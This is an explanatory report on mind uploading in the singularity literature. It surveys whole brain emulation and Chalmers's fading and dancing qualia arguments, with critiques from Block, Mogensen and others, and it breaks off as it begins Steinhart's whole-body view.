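# Mind uploading in the singularity literature: would a simulated brain have the same mental life?

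## What it means to simulate a brain, and how the question arose

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which engineers would copy a person's brain into a computer and run the copy as a program. The running copy is called an upload. Nobody has done this to a human being, but the idea is prominent in writing on the technological singularity, the conjectured point at which machines that design better machines set off runaway growth in intelligence. It is prominent there because uploading looks like a way for people to keep up. Writers on the singularity often suppose that an uploaded person would go on thinking and feeling much as before. Whether they are right depends on what one means by simulating a brain and what one takes a mind to be.

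### From brain to program

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of simulating a brain into three stages. First, researchers record the living brain's activity, because they cannot tell from the wiring alone how its neurons behave. Second, after death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, while people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map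 of the neurons and the synapses through which they act on one another. Third, modellers write a program that uses this map, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and move. The report gives figures of about 86 billion neurons for a human brain and about 300 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which researchers in the field often study.

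Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a database of low-level facts about a brain, together with the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next, would be enough to emulate it without a theory of how it works as a whole. They allow that researchers might know every component and interaction and still have no insight into how these produce consciousness. The builders of a successful emulation could therefore be unable to tell whether it felt anything.

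A simulation, in the broad sense, is a program whose states track the behaviour of some other system, in whatever detail the modeller chooses. A weather forecast comes out of one. Whole brain emulation is a much more demanding kind of simulation: it aims to match a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of detail. (Sandberg and Bostrom contrast the two words, keeping "simulation" for models that reproduce only some of a system's properties. The philosopher David Chalmers treats emulation as close simulation, which is the more convenient usage.)

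Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict definition of the difference. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a system at time *t* and *I* its input. One rule fixes the next state, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and another fixes the output, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. This condition rules out a model that gives the right outputs only because someone designed *G* to produce them. A model of a brain would probably fail the strict test, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system in which tiny initial differences grow without limit. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which requires only that the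 model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation follows a course the original might have taken.

Zanichelli and colleagues give a good example of a system that falls short of emulation. A large language model trained on somebody's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very convincingly, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, its answer will most likely be made up. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, so a chatbot built from a dead person's diary is not an upload in the sense at issue, however well it imitates them.

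How the copying happens matters to some of the arguments. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer and load the result into a computer, and the original does not survive.
- In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to do what each neuron does, and take over one at a time until no biological neuron remains.
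- In nondestructive uploading, a scan captures the same information and leaves the original brain intact, so that person and upload exist side by side.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought nondestructive scanning had poor prospects. Magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive method they considered a candidate, and the diffusion of water in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. They also did not expect gradual replacement to come first, because its devices would have to scan a living, changing brain while working as part of it.

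### Three questions

Discussions of uploading often conflate three questions: whether anyone can build a working emulation, whether it would have the same experiences as the original, and whether it would be the same person.

Building a simulated brain is a problem for neuroscience and engineering, and people can judge an attempt by comparing the simulation's activity and behaviour with the brain's.

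The question of experience is about consciousness. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like for a person to see, hear or be in pain. An accurate emulation of someone with toothache would complain of it in the words that person would have chosen, but the complaint would not prove that the emulation felt pain. Chalmers points out that no "consciousness meter" exists to settle such cases, and that an upload without consciousness would have at best a "zombified" existence. An upload might also be conscious but have different experiences from the original person's.

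An upload might have the same kind of experiences as the original person without being the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. The problem is easier to see with a nondestructive upload, because the biological person is still there to object that the upload is somebody else. One could therefore hold that a destructive upload would be fully conscious and that making it would still kill the patient. Chalmers has no settled view on whether an upload would be the same person, and writes that he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

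The rest of this report is mainly about experience, and it discusses identity only where it bears on that. The engineering literature is of little direct help. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce the "phenomenological effects of a mind". But the 2007 workshop behind their report excluded the theory of mind, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey.

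### Mousetraps and diamonds

Most of the disagreement over experience is about whether the substrate matters, meaning the physical material, such as neurons or silicon, in which a mind or a program is realised. Functionalism is the view that the substrate does not matter in itself, because mental states are determined by their causal roles and not by the material that fills those roles.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* uses mousetraps to explain functionalism. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it is a spring on a piece of wood, a box or a sheet of glue. Diamond, by contrast, is carbon in a particular lattice, so cubic zirconia would not be diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. Functionalists hold that mental states, like mousetraps, are defined by what they do. In the deliberately simple account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's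 *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. In humans some pattern of neural activity plays this part. On this account, if a state of a silicon machine played the same part, the machine would be in pain.

The older rivals of functionalism divide the ground differently:

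- Identity theorists put mental states with the diamonds: each type of mental state simply is a type of brain state.
- Traditional dualists, following Descartes, take the mind to be a non-physical substance.
- Behaviourists do without inner states and look only at how a creature acts or is disposed to act. They would have no reason to prefer an emulation to a looser simulation that behaved equally well. Functionalists do have one, since on their view the causes inside the system are what make its states mental.

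In the uploading debate, the main alternative to functionalism is biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on biological properties of brains or living bodies that a program does not reproduce. Dualists can take either side. Chalmers believes that facts about experience go beyond the physical facts, but he is a functionalist about which systems have experiences.

Functionalism has been popular for decades, partly because of an argument that Hilary Putnam made in the 1960s. Octopuses feel pain, and their brains are very unlike ours, so pain can hardly be one particular state of a mammalian brain. This is a good argument against a narrow identity theory, but it gives much weaker support to uploading, because an octopus is alive and thinks with neurons. Some functionalists argue instead that if engineers could build an artificial mind, the material must be unimportant. The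 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this begs the question, because identity theorists dispute that anyone could build a mind without duplicating brain states. One can also be a functionalist about belief and understanding but doubt that the theory extends to feeling.

### How the debate took shape

The idea of moving a mind out of its brain is older than digital computers. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without interrupting their consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its inhabitants' minds between lives. The first careful technical study was Ralph Merkle's 1989 report, which predicted a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections within a few decades.

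Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) estimated that the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions a second, and multiplied by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. His stated motive was to avoid spending a long life listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk.

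In Moravec's best-known scene, a robot surgeon simulates a patient's brain one layer at a time, removing each layer once the simulation has taken over from it, while the patient stays awake. When the skull is empty, the patient has lost neither consciousness nor train of thought. A contributor to The New York Review of Books quoted this passage with some horror. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec was content for readers to treat such proposals as thought experiments, but he considered them real and highly desirable possibilities. In the scene, however, he simply stipulates that the patient remains conscious. A biological naturalist could tell the same story, with the patient just as calm and giving the same answers, and add that the experience had faded away partway through.

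The idea of the singularity had a separate origin. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge supplied the word "singularity" in 1983. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized both the word and the hope of uploading in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected human-level artificial intelligence by 2030, based on estimates of when emulating an entire brain would be possible.

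Most academics avoided the subject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, called this a shame and set out to make the discussion more rigorous. The article grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit and appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Early on, Chalmers uses brain emulation to support the prediction that human-level AI will arrive. He measures intelligence there by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the emulation is conscious. He turns to the experience of uploads only towards the end, where he defends organizational invariance, the principle that systems with the same fine-grained causal organization have the same kind of experience. A reader can therefore accept the whole case for a singularity and still believe that uploads would have no experience.

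The journal followed the article with a symposium. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls deciding on this with Chalmers at the closing party of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. As guest editor, Awret gathered enough commentaries to fill two special issues, both published in 2012. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counts 26 of them. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, and one person each from neuroscience, physics, economics, psychology and several other fields.

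By Chalmers's own rough tally, four of the articles wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely and another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed it with sympathy. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholeheartedly so. (That makes 25. He did not place the commentary by the philosopher Richard Brown.) He also sorted all 26 by their main subject:

| Main subject | Articles |
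|---|---|
| Whether there will be a singularity, or human-level AI at all | about 12 |
| How best to manage a singularity | 3 |
| What a singularity would be like, and its consequences | 3 |
| Consciousness | 3 |
| Personal identity | 3 |
| Connections with science fiction and theology | 2 |

The list does not include uploading, because the commentators who discussed it did so while writing about something else. The fifteen-to-ten majority therefore concerns the singularity and is not evidence of support for the view that uploads would be conscious.

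Of the three articles on consciousness, by Brown, Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, only Brown's opposed organizational invariance. Kurzweil largely agreed with Chalmers. Dennett liked Chalmers's thought experiments about replacing a brain piece by piece, and wondered why they had not persuaded Chalmers to give up the belief that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised doubts about uploading, but mostly about whether anyone could copy something as changeable and complex as a brain.

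Two other contributors matter more to the question of experience than their place in the table suggests, because both also wrote about simulated minds elsewhere. Barry Dainton, a philosopher at Liverpool, dealt mainly with personal identity in his commentary. In the earlier *Innocence Lost* (2002), he distinguished experiences produced by manipulating a brain from those supposedly produced by running a program, and doubted that the program would produce any. Eric Steinhart, a philosopher who argues for simulating the whole body, not just the brain, wrote for the symposium about the singularity's links with metaphysics and religion. In *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind* (2012), he took uploading to be technically possible and offered it as a secular model of resurrection.

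## Chalmers's case that a faithful simulation would be conscious in the same way

Chalmers gives separate arguments for his 2010 prediction of human-level AI and for his view that uploads would be conscious. The prediction rests on what he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's.
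4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ in the body seems to fit that description, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. He supports the second premise by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. If so, they can emulate any machine by simulating its underlying physics. In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers allowed roughly three centuries for this: the rest of this century for cells, their connections and their plasticity, a second for any other structure that matters to intelligent behaviour,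 and a third for the body and its surroundings. The third premise is almost true by definition, because an emulation would reproduce the approximate patterns of human behaviour, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for this argument.

This stipulation lets him set aside John Searle and Ned Block, two philosophers who hold that an emulated brain might have no mind. He does not need to refute them at this point, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. (Emulation alone would not take machines far beyond people. Past a certain point, a more accurate emulation of a brain is no cleverer, so Chalmers expects some other method to carry intelligence above the human level.)

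### Organization and experience

In arguing that uploads can be conscious, Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but says the same is true of a mass of neurons. He thinks the gap is just as wide in both cases. Since he knows of no principled difference between the two, his default view is that both kinds of system can be conscious. The cases still differ in that each of us knows of at least one conscious brain, while nobody knows of a conscious computer.

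Chalmers therefore needs more than a default, and he offers a set of thought experiments. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the fullest account of them, and they also form a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* (1996). They concern functional isomorphs, which are systems whose parts have the same pattern of causal relations, whatever they are made of. A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the number of states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on the input, and by which they produce the output. It does not specify what kind of thing each component is.

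Chalmers adds two conditions. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing it neuron by neuron. Two isomorphs must also be in corresponding states at the time in question, because otherwise a sleeping twin would count as having the same organization as a twin who is awake.

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Some think that an isomorph of a conscious person might have no qualia ("absent qualia"). Others think it might have different ones ("inverted qualia"), such as the experience we call blue when it looks at a tomato. Block's example of absent qualia is the population of China, organized so that its members together carry out the functions of a brain. He finds it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a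 group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, and they do. Since intuitions about strange systems don't settle the question, he turns to systems that are only slightly strange.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms and a throbbing headache. Robot, his silicon isomorph, is in the same situation, and he assumes for the sake of argument that Robot feels nothing. A series of small steps connects the two. First, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job. Transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip computes a response, and effectors convert it back. Next, they replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can then exchange signals directly, without chemistry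 in between. They continue until no neurons remain. If glia, the other main cells of the brain, turn out to matter, they replace those as well.

At every step the organization stays the same, so the patient behaves as he would have without the surgery and never reports a change. He had rich experiences at the start and, by assumption, has none at the end, so they must have either vanished all at once or faded. If neither is possible, the assumption about Robot is wrong and the patient had experiences throughout.

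Chalmers quickly dismisses sudden loss. It would mean that swapping one neuron for a chip could wipe out a whole field of experience, and that swapping it back could restore it. Any point chosen for the loss, such as 25 or 50 per cent replacement, would be arbitrary. He also says the laws connecting brains with experience would contain a brute jump of a kind found nowhere else in nature. In the 2010 version, he adds that if replacing one component seems to cause the whole loss, we can divide it into ten parts, replace those in turn, and ask again whether the loss is sudden. Eventually, either the loss turns out to be gradual, or it depends on something tiny, such as a piece of a single neuron.

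If experience fades gradually along the series, then Joe, who is halfway along, has only faint experiences. Where the original Chalmers saw bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink. The roar of the crowd is a distant rumble, and the headache is the mildest twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph, so he still exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains of the noise and the pain. If a belief is a state with a certain functional role, he also believes what he says. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone conscious, rational and attentive could be wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but then the person's functioning changes too. A drowsy person does not judge that he is wide awake and having intense experiences.

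In Searle's version of a similar operation, the patient realizes with horror that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. This patient would not be wrong about his experience. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient could be the horror or the thought that he is going blind, unless thoughts can occur independently of everything that happens in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips are having the new thoughts. I think this reply succeeds against Searle's version, but it leaves open the possibility that Joe is mistaken about his own experience without noticing anything wrong.

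Since sudden loss and fading both look so unlikely, Chalmers concludes, without claiming to prove it, that the patient's experience most plausibly stays as it was and that Robot is therefore conscious. He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He may well be right, but a biological naturalist would make the same prediction, because the friends and relatives would behave normally on either view.

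### From some experience to the same experience

The fading argument cannot show that an isomorph has the same experiences as the original. If Robot saw blue where Chalmers saw red, the systems in between could see intermediate colours. None of them would be badly mistaken, because they would still experience every distinction they claimed to, at the intensity they claimed. This matters to anyone who wants to be uploaded, since an upload with alien experiences would not have the mental life of the original.

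To close the gap, Chalmers uses the "dancing qualia" argument:

1. Suppose that he sees red and that his silicon isomorph, in the same state, sees blue. Compare the systems at 10 per cent replacement, 20 per cent, and so on. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so some two neighbours must have noticeably different experiences.
2. Take two such neighbours. They differ only in one circuit, at most a tenth of the system, which is neural in one and silicon in the other. For simplicity, let the first see red and the second blue.
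3. Install the silicon circuit in the first system's head as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
4. Flip the switch. The first system is now physically like the second in every way that matters to its processing, so it should see blue. Flip the switch back and it should see red again.

The subject's colour experience would change each time control switched between the circuits, but he would not notice. His organization is the same whichever circuit is in control, so he would not be disposed to jump, exclaim or even lose his train of thought. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that a rational person who is paying attention would notice so large a change in experience, so he concludes that the change would not occur. The same set-up can be used to argue against absent qualia, with the experience switching between vivid and faint.

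Chalmers admits that his argument has loopholes. It does not exclude a very slight inversion, between two neighbouring shades of dark red, or an inversion at the unattended edge of the visual field. It does not apply directly to an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because nobody could swap circuits between the two, although one could test a version adjusted to the brain's speed. The argument also weakens if the switch replaces much more than one-tenth of the brain. If it replaced half, one might say that it created a new person, who would notice no change. Chalmers finds all these positions unattractive because each makes experience depend on organization in most cases and on something else in a few.

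He also says there is no point in running the experiment, because we know the subject would report an unbroken experience of red. He expects such a report to be hard to dispute. But the set-up guarantees this report whether or not the subject's colour experience switches back and forth, so the report could not be evidence for either view. The argument depends entirely on the principle that people notice large changes in their experience.

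### Organizational invariance

Together, the two arguments lead to the strict form of organizational invariance, on which a functional isomorph has experiences qualitatively identical to the original's. Chalmers holds that consciousness is an organizational invariant, like being a computer. A simulated computer is therefore a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm is not wet because wetness is not an organizational invariant.

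The principle applies to much more than silicon. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who do the same work. These people are then gradually consolidated, with each component's state recorded on paper, until a single clerk does everything. He accepts that if the marks on paper keep the same causal organization, the system has the original's experiences, though the clerk who keeps it running does not. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the principle, but Chalmers can answer that they must then say at what point the experience was lost.

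Chalmers calls his view nonreductive functionalism because he holds that organization determines experience, but doesn't claim that experience is nothing more than organization. He argues only that absent and inverted qualia are impossible under our world's laws of nature, as faster-than-light travel is. He sees no contradiction in the idea of a world with different laws where silicon isomorphs feel nothing.

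The thought experiments cannot support anything stronger, for two reasons. Joe's predicament is very implausible but intelligible, and the reasoning starts from the fact that human brains are conscious, which people know from experience and cannot derive from the brain's physical structure. Property dualists, who believe that experience involves properties beyond the physical ones, can therefore accept the principle, and so can many physicalists.

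This combination puzzled Dennett. Chalmers replies that the arguments only put brains and their isomorphs on a par. The gap, if any, in our understanding of how neurons give rise to experience is equally large for chips. Brown argued that, on a biological view, a perfect simulation of a person inside a perfect simulation of our physics would be a physical duplicate without consciousness. Chalmers answers that a simulated brain is made of silicon, not neurons, so it duplicates only the functions. A biological naturalist can accept this and still deny that the simulation feels anything.

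### Can a program do a neuron's job?

The argument so far assumes that functional isomorphs of brains are possible. An upload that runs on a computer also requires that a program can calculate what a neuron does from the signals it receives. Chalmers calls this a substantive claim and assumes it to get to the question of consciousness. If neurons do something that no computation can reproduce, no program can be a functional isomorph of a brain.

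Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, attacked the 2010 article on related grounds in the symposium. As Chalmers describes it, Bringsjord's main argument is that machines that can compute only what a Turing machine can, such as ordinary computers, can never create machines that exceed this limit, and so can never produce superintelligence. Bringsjord adds that humans already exceed the limit, which would mean that such machines can't produce even human-level AI.

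Chalmers makes four replies:

- Intelligence does not depend on the class of functions a system can compute. If human beings are within Turing's limit, then mice, apes and Einstein are all within it too, and there may be plenty of room above Einstein.
- If nature contains processes that go beyond the limit, an ordinary AI that can observe and manipulate the physical world might use them to assemble a machine that goes beyond it as well.
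- There is little reason to think that human beings are beyond the limit. Bringsjord has argued for this elsewhere from Gödel's theorem, which concerns truths that a formal system cannot prove, but Chalmers thinks that such arguments fail.
- If human beings are beyond the limit, some natural process must make this possible, and engineers could presumably use the same process in an artificial system.

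These replies defend the prediction of intelligent machines, but they are less useful to someone who hopes to be uploaded. An artificial brain that exploited noncomputable physics would not be a program, and nobody could run it on an ordinary computer. For uploading in the usual sense, Chalmers needs the relevant workings of the human brain to be computable. He has not proved this, although he is right that the burden of proof lies with those who deny it.

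The discovery that neurons are uncomputable would not refute organizational invariance, which is the conditional claim that if something has a brain's fine-grained organization, it has the same experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is consistent with the hypothesis that only neurons, glia and the like could have that organization. If that hypothesis is true, there would be no conscious uploads even if Chalmers is right about the principle.

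Critics of the neuron doctrine say that action potentials, the spikes by which neurons signal, are only part of the brain activity relevant to consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a framework for sorting objections to digital consciousness, suggests that this claim can be read as a constraint on which algorithms would suffice for consciousness, rather than as an objection to digital consciousness. Chalmers can accept such a constraint, since he allows for replacing glia and parts of neurons as well as whole neurons. The constraint would make an isomorph harder to build, as would the neuronal plasticity Greenfield describes, but it would not show that the isomorph lacked experience.

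Experience itself could also prevent a faithful simulation. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) uses the replacement of a brain region to argue against epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects. If a classical computer circuit cannot be conscious and it takes over part of someone's brain, then on the epiphenomenalist's view some qualia might disappear while the brain went on working as before. The paper argues that this is contradictory because we know when we have based a decision on conscious experience and when on a gut feeling.

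This is close to Chalmers's own complaint about Joe, but it leaves another way to resist his conclusion. If experience affects the brain and a chip has none, the chip might fail to do the neuron's job. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for non-physical influences on the brain, and that engineers could probably emulate the causal role of experience if it has one, but he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

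### Could anyone be so wrong about their own experience?

The case against fading depends on the claim that rational, attentive people are generally right about what they are experiencing. Some neurological patients are badly wrong about this, such as people with Anton syndrome, who have lost their sight but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients are not fully rational, and that a person whose belief-forming mechanisms have broken down might believe anything, including that he is Napoleon. Joe shows no such breakdown, since he converses sensibly, draws reasonable inferences and has no psychiatric disorder.

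Block challenged this reply in 2023. As Mogensen reports, Block thinks that on a natural reading something is badly wrong with Joe, because the processes by which he judges his own experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers says these processes work as well as anyone's, because Joe is a functional isomorph of a healthy person. But that defines health in terms of functional organization, and the two sides disagree about whether organization is all that matters. Mogensen agrees that this is a weakness but thinks it may be repairable, since Joe's condition is bizarre whatever we call it.

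Block's complaint is fair. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is faulty in a cold room, even if an identical one next door reads correctly. Similarly, Joe's introspection could be faulty even though its internal workings match those of someone who is right. Chalmers therefore cannot rule out the error by definition, but that does not make the error likely. Anton syndrome gives only limited support, because a patient who denies being blind will fail a simple eye test, while Joe would pass every test.

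Healthy people make mistakes about their experience too. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, points out that most of us believe our vision is detailed and colourful out to the edges. Anyone who stares at a fixed point while a friend holds things up at the side will find it surprisingly hard to identify the objects or name their colours. Frankish explains that our eyes dart about collecting detail, and that we take information to be present in experience when it is merely available. So a sane and attentive person can be wrong about a large part of the visual field for a lifetime. But the friend's test exposes the mistake, because it shows up in what the person can do. Chalmers needs to exclude an error that makes no difference to anything a person can do. No one has documented such an error, but no one could have, which limits how much we can infer from the lack of examples.

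These cases rest on a disagreement about what makes Joe's reports trustworthy. Those who deny that Robot is conscious already believe that a silicon brain can sincerely report vivid experiences and be wrong. Joe's reports come from a system with the same organization, so it is unclear why they should be any more reliable. Chalmers answers that there is nobody in Robot to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious subject and ought to be in touch with his own experiences. That expectation is reasonable for the conscious beings we know, but they all have brains made entirely of living cells. Mogensen lists several philosophers, including Block, who are willing to give it up for cases like Joe's.

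The dancing argument puts still more weight on introspection. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, imagines a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same input before and after the switch. He sees nothing absurd in introspection then missing a real difference in experience. Frankish cites change blindness, the well-documented failure of observers to notice large changes in a scene, as further evidence that people have false beliefs about their experience. Observers typically miss such changes when something like a blink or a brief interruption keeps the change from drawing attention, whereas Chalmers's subject is looking straight at the apple. Still, in both cases a person can notice a change only if some process in the brain registers it, and no process registers the switch.

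Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, find a gap in the reasoning. They call the system with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the one with the silicon cortex SiliBob. When someone flips the switch, CarboBob's experience of red gives way to SiliBob's experience of blue, but it does not follow that either system experiences a change. Chalmers speaks throughout of "my" experience changing, which suggests an inner viewer who watches the output of first one cortex and then the other. Van Heuveln and colleagues think the puzzle disappears without this picture.

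The objection does not depend on counting people, so a defender could not answer it by saying that someone who receives an artificial part for a tenth of the brain remains one person. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that a system can experience a change in what it sees only by recalling what it saw before. If recalling a colour also uses the visual cortex, SiliBob's memory of the apple would come through the silicon circuit and might be blue as well, so it would not clash with what SiliBob now sees. This is a serious problem for the dancing argument. According to Mogensen, Chalmers once considered that argument stronger than the fading argument but now prefers the fading argument. If only the fading argument works, an upload would have experiences, but they might differ in kind from the original's.

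### Sudden loss and vague boundaries

In the fading argument, Chalmers allows that experience might in principle diminish bit by bit, and rejects this only because of what it would imply about people like Joe. People sometimes mistake the argument for a sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, so a single grain must be a heap. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets it out in roughly this form: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness stays the same, and repeating the step gives a conscious silicon brain. That version is a bad argument because it assumes that small changes never add up, which Chalmers does not assume.

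The paper also presents the argument as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind, but Chalmers is himself a property dualist and uses it against the view that biology matters to consciousness.

His dismissal of sudden loss has attracted criticism of its own. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, question the assumption that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. As Mogensen describes their example, *H* measures the vividness of experience, *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons, and

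d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

The vividness, *H*, settles where the right-hand side is zero. When *L* is above −1/4 (the scale is arbitrary), *H* can settle at a stable positive value, which falls only to about 0.7 as *L* falls towards −1/4. Below −1/4, *H* can settle only at zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore extinguish a fairly vivid experience, although the equation contains no jump.

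Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience obeys such an equation. Mogensen adds that *H* still passes through every value on its way down to zero, and the equation alone does not determine whether this takes a moment or a year. During the decline, the subject's experience fades without the subject noticing. The example shows that Chalmers was too quick to infer a brute jump in the laws of nature from a sudden loss of experience, but it gives no reason to expect such a loss.

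Mogensen's own proposal avoids both fading and sudden loss. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. As the surgeons replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Somewhere in the middle there is no fact about whether it is one, just as there is no fact about how many grains make a heap. Joe is a borderline case, so it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and it is definitely false that he has any other. He does not see pink, so the case does not involve someone who is definitely conscious but wrong about what he sees. And there is no particular pair of neighbours in the series of whom it is true that one has the experience and the next lacks it.

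Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of Plato.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a precise boundary that we cannot discover. On their view, a single neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none. Mogensen argues that this would be less mysterious than it sounds. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. In the same way, the content of an experience might stay the same while whatever carries it decays, and then suddenly disappear.

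The proposal also has to handle a case in which the surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information and leave the others alone. A biological naturalist would presumably say that the patient has lost visual experience and kept the rest. But then the patient is blind without noticing, and Chalmers's argument applies again. To prevent this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of a whole, and that the corresponding patterns of brain activity produce no experience on their own. The patient then never has a definite experience with the vision missing.

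Chalmers cannot easily object to this holism, since he has defended a version of it himself. Others reject it because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for a person to report, which casts doubt on the fading argument's premise that people are generally right about their experience. Mogensen allows that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism that do not raise this doubt.

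The holistic view has its own problem. If a patient's artificial visual cortex is extensive enough to make it unclear whether the overall pattern is still brain activity, then it is also unclear whether the patient hears the crowd or feels the headache, even though the neurons that encode sound and pain are untouched. On this view, there would be no fact of the matter about whether the patient was in pain. Biological naturalists may find this easier to accept than a silicon mind, and Mogensen has shown that they can accept it without implying that Joe is wrong about his experience. But while this lets them resist Chalmers's argument, it gives no independent reason to think that a silicon isomorph would feel nothing.

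## Steinhart's case for simulating the whole body

In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace a patient's neurons, and glia if glia turn out to matter, but leave the rest of the body alone. Like Chalmers, Eric Steinhart, a philosopher at William Paterson University and a former computer scientist, is a functionalist who expects a good enough copy of a person to be conscious. But he thinks the mind extends well beyond the head, so copying only the brain would leave out part of the mind.

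### What a transplanted brain leaves behind

Steinhart (2001), in *Persons Versus Brains*, develops this view by thinking about transplants, not uploads. His target is a slogan of the philosopher Roland Puccetti: "Where goes a brain, there goes a person." In the usual story, surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the philosopher telling the story concludes that the patient who wakes up, Brownson, is Brown. Steinhart reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

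1. A person is the same thing as a psyche, meaning the whole system of psychological features and functions found in a normal human organism.
2. The brain alone realizes the psyche.
3. Therefore the brain alone realizes the person, and the person goes wherever the brain goes.

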